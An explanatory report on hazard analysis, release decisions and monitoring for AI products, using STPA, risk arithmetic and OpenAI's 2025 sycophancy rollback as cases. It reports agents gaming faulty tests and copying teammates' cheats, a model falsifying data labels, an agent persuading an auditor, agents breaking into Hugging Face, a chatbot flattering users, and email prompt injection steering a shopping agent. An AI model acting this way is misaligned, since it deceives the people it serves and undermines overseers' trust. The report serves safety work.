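A program tested the rules on a formal model of the calendar agent by checking every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and email the participants.

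This guarantee is stronger than a low failure rate in a test, but it applies to a simplified description of an agent. The program that would enforce the rules on a real agent had not yet been built. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, because the rule lets the appointment through if nobody marks it as private.

### What researchers found when they tried STPA

Mylius applied the method to a published safety argument, a sketch of how an AI company could justify letting an untrusted agent work on its own code. He listed six losses and 18 hazards, published four of the hazards, and followed one through all four steps. He then selected four unsafe control actions and looked for their causes. Some were technical, such as a bug in the function that resets the agent's memory and no check that the reset had worked. Some were human, such as an auditor whom the agent had persuaded to approve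 suspicious work. Others were organisational. In one scenario, staff detect an attempt to steal code but delay the shutdown because they lack the authority to overrule research managers who want the work finished.

Testing the model would not have revealed that last cause. Still, the exercise doesn't prove that STPA is better than the alternatives. The original safety argument was only a sketch and was not meant to be complete, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

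Carlucci and colleagues analysed coding agents at a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One unsafe action they identified is a stop command that comes too late. The person responsible may recognise the danger but have to wait for a slow approval procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue. The shopping agent has the same weakness if the vendor's monitoring program reads conversations only after they end, since by then the order has gone through.

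They also used the related Functional Resonance Analysis Method to look for problems that build up from ordinary variation in people's work. In one pattern it produced, which applies to almost any AI vendor, the company switches to a new model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on three systems: a simple statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. For the sepsis warning, one hazard is that a doctor makes the wrong diagnosis. Even if an audit of the model alone found its accuracy and fairness acceptable, a baby could still die because the doctor trusted a wrong alert or misread a correct one.

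The control structure can also change while the software stays the same. The sepsis alert is advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but the analysis has to treat it as an order if the hospital requires them to act on it. In all three cases, the researchers found missing feedback between teams. For example, model developers often work with data that another group collected years earlier and have no way to ask that group about it.

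These studies show that the steps can be applied to AI and that they identify plausible hazards with causes outside the model. None followed a product into use to see whether the hazards were real or whether the new requirements prevented harm. The closest evidence comes from a pilot at Google, cited by Mylius, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. They concluded that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If they are right, that is a small amount of work for the benefit, but their conclusion concerns reliability and was reached in hindsight, and Thomas, who helped develop STPA, co-wrote the pilot's report.

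### Hazards that appear only between agents

Much stronger evidence about interactions comes from experiments on cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

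When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

A vendor that tested a single agent would have measured a cheating rate of 7% and might have considered that low enough. An analysis that examined each part separately would also have passed the automatic checker, because it worked as its designers intended. In STPA terms, accepting the cheat is a wrongly given command, and the shared record passes it on to every agent as a sign of what is allowed. Another of Vaid's experiments supports this reading. When lone agents read one added sentence saying that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had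 seen no other agent do it.

A better checker only partly solves the problem. When an AI reviewer read the programs, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The record may show agents how to cheat as well as whether cheating is allowed. Warnings from honest teammates helped a great deal if they came early enough. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, and 82% if it had already labelled it "accepted". Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept a program only after it has passed hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the system accepts it.

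Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents where each could see six neighbours' work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the task. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% is therefore a poor estimate for any other product, but a vendor whose agents read each other's work has good reason to test them together.

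### Using language models to do the analysis

Going through every command in four ways is slow and repetitive, so it suits a language model. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails through ChatGPT. They identified 20 groups of people the app could affect, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and merged the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. They found that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions or in ecologically sensitive areas, which they say they would not have anticipated otherwise.

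A list of 50 hazards isn't much use until someone decides which ones matter. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards against three for their demonstration: weak personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They did not pursue the hazard of dangerous trails. That is fine in a demonstration, but a vendor with limited time could easily make the same choice for a real product.

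Language models have been poor at helping with this choice. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on cases from 3,000 real hazard analyses by car-industry engineers. Each case involves a car that accelerates when it shouldn't. The models were nearly perfect at listing who would be at risk but much worse at describing the chain of events, where the best score for agreement with the engineers was 0.2 out of 1.

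The models also did badly at choosing the risk class, which determines how strict the safety requirements are. The best model scored 0.261 on a scale where 1 is perfect and every class counts equally. The models made the serious error of putting 14.9% of the hazards for which engineers had set special safety requirements in the class that needs none. This rose to 41% when the models were asked to write out their reasoning. Newer models may well do better, but for now Wu and colleagues sensibly advise using a model to explore hazards and draft documents, while experts concentrate on the context that models leave out and on whether a driver could regain control.

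*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of models, their tendency to skip steps. For every command, its tool creates a slot for each of the four kinds of unsafe action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This ensures that the model considers all four kinds, but not that it fills the slots well. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The paper also identifies failures that reviewers should look for, including safety standards that do not exist and requirements too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

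Experts have generally found hazard analyses drafted by language models useful but uneven. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), one expert judged the unsafe actions and causes listed by the model mostly correct and useful. An earlier study by Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's responses. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), which cites that figure, raises the concern that managers who see a model draft an analysis in minutes will stop giving engineers time to think about unusual cases. The vendor would then have a longer list of hazards, but its engineers would spend less time considering what the list had missed.

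### When another company built the model

The trail app runs on a model from OpenAI. As far as Hong and colleagues could tell, the app's only safeguards were its developer's instructions and whatever was built into ChatGPT. This arrangement is common, and each company can easily assume that the other has done the hazard analysis. But OpenAI doesn't know which trails are dangerous after heavy rain, and the app's developer can't retrain the model.

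It is reasonable for each company to analyse the hazards it can control. The model developer should analyse behaviour that would cause trouble in many products, such as obeying instructions hidden in an email or giving detailed advice on self-harm. It also decides who may use the model and for what. It should tell vendors what it has found and warn them before it changes the model.

The vendor should analyse the product, including who uses it, what it has permission to do, and what happens when the model makes a mistake. For the shopping agent, the developer can measure how often the model follows instructions in a stranger's email, but only the vendor knows that the result could be an order for gift cards. If the developer won't share its measurements, the vendor should assume that the model will sometimes follow such instructions, and limit purchases in the payment service.

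Someone must also look for hazards that arise between the two companies, and the vendor is best placed to do so because it assembles the product. It can draw both companies in the same control structure and check what feedback passes between them. In Rismani and colleagues' example of the sepsis warning, a wrong diagnosis could come from a gap in the data, a fault in the model, a doctor's misunderstanding, or several of these at once. Analyzing each separately would miss the combinations.

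### OpenAI and Replika

In 2020, a model developer found a serious hazard in a customer's product. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the episode as part of an investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

Replika, an app that let users create AI friends, was built on OpenAI's language model. Many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. This alarmed Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI. She tested how the company's model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicide, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

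Krueger had connected the fact that vulnerable people depended on the product with the fact that the model inside it could give them dangerous advice. Each would have looked less alarming alone. Replika was in a better position to observe users' dependence, and OpenAI was in a better position to test the model for dangerous advice.

Krueger and others at OpenAI thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

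That dealt with one customer and one kind of content, but people can also come to depend on a chatbot that never sends an erotic message. OpenAI launched its own chatbot, ChatGPT, in late 2022, but its first study of how ChatGPT affected users' emotional well-being came only after a new voice feature in May 2024. Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

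According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the debate over Replika took place in memos and on Slack. Concerns recorded there are easy to overlook when a company starts a new product. A permanent hazard record, with a named person responsible for each entry, would have made someone at OpenAI reconsider dependence before ChatGPT's launch. It would not have settled the argument about what adults should be free to do.

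### Where the search stops

STPA starts from a description of the system, and the description of a general-purpose product is never complete. Doshi and colleagues restrict their approach to agents with a narrow task because they think it is too hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. A vendor that wants to sell a general agent can still analyse the worst things the agent's permissions allow, whatever the user is trying to do. The shopping agent, for example, can only spend money, send messages and move mail. But this analysis doesn't work for harm done by conversation alone, as in Replika's case, because the product needs no special permission to cause it.

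The list of hazards also has no definite end. Two analysts will draw the system differently and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues call their own results a set of candidates rather than a complete list. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people do the analysis and comparing their lists.

The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose each team finds 20 severe hazards, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all severe hazards, which would make the total 40. Together the teams have found 30, so about 10 remain. The real number is probably higher, because this estimate assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, whereas both teams will tend to find the obvious ones.

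Teams usually run out of time before they have found every hazard. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex systems or teach the subject. One had developed a new method of hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule. Another said the work is never done, because the team must start again as soon as it finishes. Most teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets and updated them by hand. To save time, Mylius suggests choosing the most serious losses first and examining only the unsafe actions that could lead to them. This is probably the best a small vendor can do, though it means deciding which losses are serious before the search begins.

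Martelaro and colleagues heard that some organisations avoid hazard analysis because a written record of a known danger could make them culpable. Outside regulated industries, companies have little incentive to do it. Of the 37 people the researchers approached, only eight took part in the study, and two of those asked to see the questions first to make sure they were allowed to answer.

Some organisations do hazard analysis for show. A consultant complained that some do it mainly to placate newer employees. Another interviewee said that a designer on the team was usually left out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title", although a designer would probably know the most about how users misread a screen. There were too few interviews to show how common this is. An outsider can check a particular company by asking which features it changed or dropped because of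 the analysis. If it changed or dropped none, either the first design was unusually good or nobody used the results.

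## How the decision to release is made

Some risk remains even after engineers have built every safeguard listed in the hazard analysis. Before launch, someone has to estimate that risk and decide whether to accept it. The estimate is often very uncertain, because a fault that never appears in testing can still harm thousands of people if the product has hundreds of millions of users.

### Estimating how many people a hazard will harm

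The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

*people harmed = users × share who meet the hazard × chance of an unsafe response × chance that it leads to harm*

One hazard for the shopping agent is that it obeys instructions in a stranger's email. Suppose it has 2 million users, 5% of them receive such an email in a year, the agent obeys 1% of these emails, and 30% of the resulting orders cost the user money. An estimated 300 users would then lose money each year. The vendor can't do much about how many scam emails people receive. Retraining the model to obey half as often would still leave 150 victims a year, but the payment service's check on orders could prevent nearly all the losses.

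*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a risk estimate must be based on a scenario, meaning a chain of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. According to the paper, most published risk estimates for AI only measure what a model can do, such as how well it answers questions about viruses. That score helps estimate one link in the chain, but it doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse the answers or how many would succeed.

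Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a tenth of the agent's users are on many scammers' lists. Of this group, 32% receive a malicious email, and 70% of the resulting orders cost them money because they seldom check their accounts. For everyone else, the figures are 2% and about 26%. The averages are still 5% and 30%, but the number of victims rises from 300 to about 540. Last month's rate may also be too low for next month, because attackers adapt. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first hundred attempts failed will use what they learned in the next one.

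If the vendor has no data for some factors, it can ask experts for a range for each and calculate the result thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. The result may still be very uncertain. The vendor knows how many users it has, but if each of the other three numbers could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from 11 to 8,100. Touzet and colleagues favour putting numbers on risks, but they warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones.

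### Deciding how much risk to accept

The vendor also needs a severity scale, because one death matters more than three hundred unwanted gift cards. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by its coding agents from 0 to 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 behaviour is part of a broader plan that conflicts with what people want from the model.

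This scale ranks behaviour by its kind rather than by the damage it causes. An agent that carelessly deleted a hospital's only copy of its records could get a 3, while one that plotted without achieving anything would get a 4. That makes sense for spotting a dangerous model early, but it poorly predicts how much harm a product will do.

A severity scale can also hide problems, because staff usually read only the worst cases. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its reviewers mainly read transcripts that an automated monitor had rated level 3 or 4. OpenAI tested how the monitor would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor still rated 95% of level-3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. Reviewers would therefore have missed most cases of a new kind of serious misbehaviour.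 OpenAI was developing further stages that would pass unusual low-level cases to reviewers.

An acceptance threshold is the level of risk above which the vendor will not launch. It works best if the vendor sets it before seeing the results, since people who want to launch can easily find reasons to accept a number they already have. The main objection is that the vendor profits from the launch while choosing how much risk other people bear. Touzet and colleagues suggest that independent experts could audit developers' risk estimates, and regulators could then compare those estimates with limits that policymakers set in advance.

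The vendor must also decide whether the threshold limits the risk to each user or the total number of victims. A risk of one in a million per user means one victim for a product with a million users and 800 for a product with 800 million. A limit on total victims would require the largest vendors to be the safest per user, which seems fair to me, since they can also afford the most testing. Some vendors set no number and only check whether the new version is about as safe as the last one. Under that rule, a product can become slightly less safe with every update and still pass each time.

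A threshold also gives the vendor no reason to improve a product that already meets it. British safety law deals with this by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means they must add a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. Suppose the payment check costs €200,000 a year and prevents 270 losses of €400 each, or €108,000. A vendor that simply compared costs and benefits would reject the check. Under the British rule it should probably build it, because a cost less than twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

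The rule also has weaknesses. It relies on the company's own cost estimates, and someone has to put a price on harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It sets no upper limit on risk, so a very dangerous product could pass if every further safeguard were ruinously expensive. The company therefore needs both a maximum level of risk that it won't exceed and a duty to keep reducing risk below that level.

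Showing that the worst outcomes are unlikely may not be enough to justify release. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees about a neural network, though they sometimes can about the ordinary software around it, such as the payment check.

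### Why clean tests do not rule out rare harms

If a vendor runs 3,000 tests for a dangerous response and finds none, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The Canadian statistician Hanley popularised this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because no patient has yet had a particular complication. The 1% limit in the flattery test comes from applying this rule to 300 flawed plans.

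If 800 million people each meet the dangerous situation once, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 800,000 unsafe responses. That is the upper limit from the tests at 95% confidence, and the true number may be zero. To lower the limit to 80, the vendor would need 30 million tests with no unsafe responses.

Even this bound assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader catches every failure. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent tests. If the grader catches only three-quarters of failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 4/*n*.

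In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the monitor flagged 34 responses at level 3 or above and none at level 4. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 on the rate of level-4 flags. However, in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, the model's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so it may behave differently in real work. OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

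Some faults appear only in very large tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. For an earlier model, 100 runs of the same task were enough, because it falsified labels in 36 of them. A 100-run test would have had an 84% chance of missing the fault in Astra.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method than counting clean tests. It estimates how likely each test question is to produce the bad response, even if that chance is tiny. The highest of these probabilities grows predictably as the number of questions increases, so the method can extrapolate to far more questions than were tested. The paper's forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many. That would take the vendor from 3,000 questions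 to 3 million, still far short of 800 million. The vendor also has to know which bad response to look for.

OpenAI now tests new models on recent conversations with users, removing the older model's answer and having the candidate model write a new one. In a study of GPT-5.4, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method correctly predicted whether behaviours would rise or fall in 92% of cases where their real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method to estimate that about 0.056% of the model's answers, or 1 in 1,800, would potentially break the policy on harassment if no other safeguard stopped them. OpenAI called the method experimental and said that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Outsiders can't easily check the estimates, because OpenAI and other developers usually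 can't share private conversations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release gate is a check that can stop a launch if the product fails it. Many pre-launch checks only inform the people who decide. The difference mattered on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company withdrew the update four days later because the new version flattered users.

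OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company made and checked the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and adjusting the models to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

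Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably pushed the model further towards flattery. In some cases the memory feature made this worse.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks.

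| Check | What it measured | Role in the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Evidence of usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether malicious users could get harmful help, plus topics such as suicide | Could block a launch | Did not block it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Advice | Some found it "slightly off" |
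| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Evidence of what users liked | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, some users get a new version while others keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups behave. The expert testers were experienced staff who knew OpenAI's behaviour specification well. According to OpenAI, some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy and researchers working on related problems, but its release process included no test for it.

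OpenAI launched the update despite its testers' unease because users in the A/B tests had responded well. It later called the decision "the wrong call". It hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update had also encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive plans, which the company recognised as a possible danger to their mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

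New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, then A/B tested the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users in these tests preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had become an important measure for the product team, which was trying to increase use of ChatGPT.

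The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, Model Behavior, then tried HH and objected that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Perhaps the team discussed it on Slack but never recorded it as a formal test result. If so, the people deciding on the launch could have known about the problem without any procedure requiring them to resolve it.

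Users complained immediately after the launch. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

The rollback helped less than OpenAI's account suggests. It restored GG, a version from late March, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had that problem. The company kept GG to avoid losing the version's gains in maths, science and coding.

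The release process had no gate for sycophancy, meaning a test with a limit that the model had to meet. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The expert testers provided a weaker check, because they could object but had no formal power to stop the launch, and their judgement was overruled.

The A/B test could not make up for either of these, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval and then tested whether users approved, so a model that flatters people would do well on both the reward signal and the test. An A/B test can show what users like, but a vendor needs separate evidence about whether it is good for them.

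### What OpenAI promised and what it did

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination (making up facts), deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, consider trials with volunteers, and explain even small updates.

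GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the lower score alone could overstate the improvement, but the A/B results come from real conversations and make it more credible. The card's section on sycophancy gives no score that would have blocked the launch.

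In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI made tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and for ChatGPT's responses to signs of psychosis or mania, part of its standard review before release. It still released three later updates that each did worse than the previous version on at least one sensitive topic. The details are in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

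| Model | Offline tests, compared with the previous version | Tests with real users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on mental health and emotional reliance | Slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, both with low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Worse on self-harm and sexual content | No increase seen in bad responses on self-harm |
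| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Significantly worse on self-harm in long simulated conversations | No increase seen in bad responses on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance |

In the last two cases, OpenAI went ahead with the release when the offline tests showed signs of a problem but the tests with real users did not. This resembles what it had promised not to do, but in 2026 it used the tests with real users to look for harmful answers, whereas in April 2025 they measured whether people liked the model. OpenAI also designs the offline tests to be much harder than ordinary conversations, so a lower score may not mean more harm in everyday use.

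Still, an A/B test is a weak way to rule out a rare fault in a model. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gets a dangerous answer, and the new version makes this 50% more common. With 100,000 conversations in each group, the vendor would expect about 10 dangerous answers from the old version and 15 from the new one, a difference that chance could easily hide. OpenAI acknowledged in November 2025 that small A/B tests left wide error bars for such rare events. In both 2026 launches, it said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. If a model has failed a gate and the vendor doesn't yet know why, it is safer to find out before launch, at least when the topic is suicide.

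None of the three reports includes a result for sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it internally, but outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the problem that led to the promise has returned.

OpenAI has done better on other parts of its promise. Its *Deployment safety* page now lists separate safety reports for small updates, such as the October 2026 changes to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company introduced alignment tests for GPT-6 Astra. These check whether the model stays within what people have authorised, and could block even use inside the company. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

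OpenAI publishes these reports for models it has released, so they are a biased sample for judging whether behaviour problems now block launches. It may have held back other versions without saying so. The reports show that OpenAI measures more than it did in April 2025, but not that a bad result on behaviour has ever stopped a launch.

### The case for releasing early and correcting fast

A vendor could reply that some faults appear only in real use, so the safest policy is to release quickly, watch closely and correct mistakes fast. OpenAI made a version of this argument after the rollback, saying that it couldn't predict every issue and that real use helps it notice subtle problems such as changes in tone. The rule of three supports this argument, because no vendor can run 30 million realistic tests for every hazard.

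Delay can also harm people, so a vendor that counts only the harm a new version might do will delay too often. On OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced, including on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Holding it back because of the self-harm result would have left users with the less accurate model for longer.

The argument is a much weaker defence of the GPT-4o update. The updated model flattered users often enough for them to notice within a day or two, so a few hundred well-chosen test questions would very probably have caught the problem. Expert testers had already noticed something wrong. Real use did reveal how strongly the public would react, but OpenAI could have discovered the flattery without releasing the update to hundreds of millions of people.

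The correction also took longer than those four days. The version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic, and GPT-5, which was less validating, did not replace it until August. A vendor that relies on fast correction should test the version it would roll back to before a rollback is needed.

Releasing to a small group first keeps some of the benefits of real use while exposing fewer people. If 5 million users each meet a dangerous situation once and the vendor can confirm that none received an unsafe response, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 480 cases among 800 million people. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 800,000. But the vendor has to measure the right thing, and when OpenAI tried the April update on a small group, the measurements it chose made the update look good. OpenAI's proposed trials with volunteers would at least let users say what was wrong.

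Replaying old conversations can also reveal some faults before anyone is exposed to them. It is less useful for problems that build up over time, because the candidate model writes only the latest answer in a conversation that an older model shaped. For example, it could catch one flattering answer, but not how weeks of flattery change a person.

How far a vendor can rely on fast correction therefore depends on the harm. The shopping agent's vendor can refund an unwanted gift card, and the customer will probably complain within days. Nobody can reverse a suicide, and a person who is becoming deluded may be too pleased with the chatbot encouraging the delusion to complain. For harms like these, the vendor needs strict gates before release and must search for signs of trouble afterwards without waiting for complaints. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in April 2025 OpenAI was searching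 conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

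## How products are monitored after release

Post-release monitoring means collecting evidence of how a product behaves in use and acting on that evidence. Vendors mostly find the problems they look for. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI was not yet searching for signs of distress, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not see how many disturbing conversations people were having with ChatGPT.

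*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how large vendors monitor their products in layers. Fast classifiers screen what users type and what the model writes. Slower classifiers re-examine the conversations the fast ones flag, and other programs periodically search stored logs. User complaints and tests by outsiders can reveal some of what these programs miss.

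A vendor would want to notice when a user is becoming psychotic and its product is making it worse. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his neighbours could be reading his internet traffic. Over the next three weeks, in separate chats, he asks about devices that pick up thoughts and mentions that he is hardly sleeping. The chatbot agrees that something odd is going on.

### Classifiers on live traffic

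In October 2025 OpenAI described classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time. To find child sexual abuse material, it also used blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Blocklists work for material that somebody has already identified. A classifier can also catch new material, but only if the message looks dangerous when it arrives, and none of the man's messages does.

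OpenAI has since tried to connect warning signs across chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", in which a model notes earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to use for a limited time. On difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 28% or from 70% to 97%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, which could make ChatGPT too cautious with someone in no danger. The work covers self-harm and violence but not delusions, so the man's chats probably wouldn't produce a summary.

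### Why most alerts are false

Detectors for rare dangers can raise mostly false alarms, like the filter that mostly blocked harmless requests. Suppose 1,000 of every million conversations are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 900 dangerous conversations and 9,990 harmless ones (1% of 999,000), so only about 8% of its alerts are real. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a rare disease.

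If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, the 10,890 alerts from a million daily conversations would take about 908 hours to review. A vendor whose reviewers each read for six hours a day would need about 150 of them every day, and they would spend most of their time on harmless chats. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

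A slower classifier that reads the whole conversation can reduce the number of alerts. The second row below shows the result if it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones.

| Per million conversations | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Dangerous cases missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast detector only | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 | 908 |
| Fast detector, then slower check | 810 | about 500 | 62% | 190 | 109 |

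The drawback is another 90 missed cases. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they are calculated as if the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated. Both could easily misclassify a crime novelist's chat about poisons.

What a vendor can safely do without a human reviewer depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. If it blocked every conversation that the fast detector flagged, it would block about eleven harmless ones for each dangerous one, but showing a helpline number in all of them would do little harm. OpenAI has divided the work roughly along these lines. In a 2024 report, it described a system that tracks each account's rule violations and automatically sends warnings. OpenAI says that conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt other people go to a small trained team that can ban the account. It is harder to decide whether to notify a parent without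 human review, because a false alarm could do real damage at home and a missed danger could lead to a child's death.

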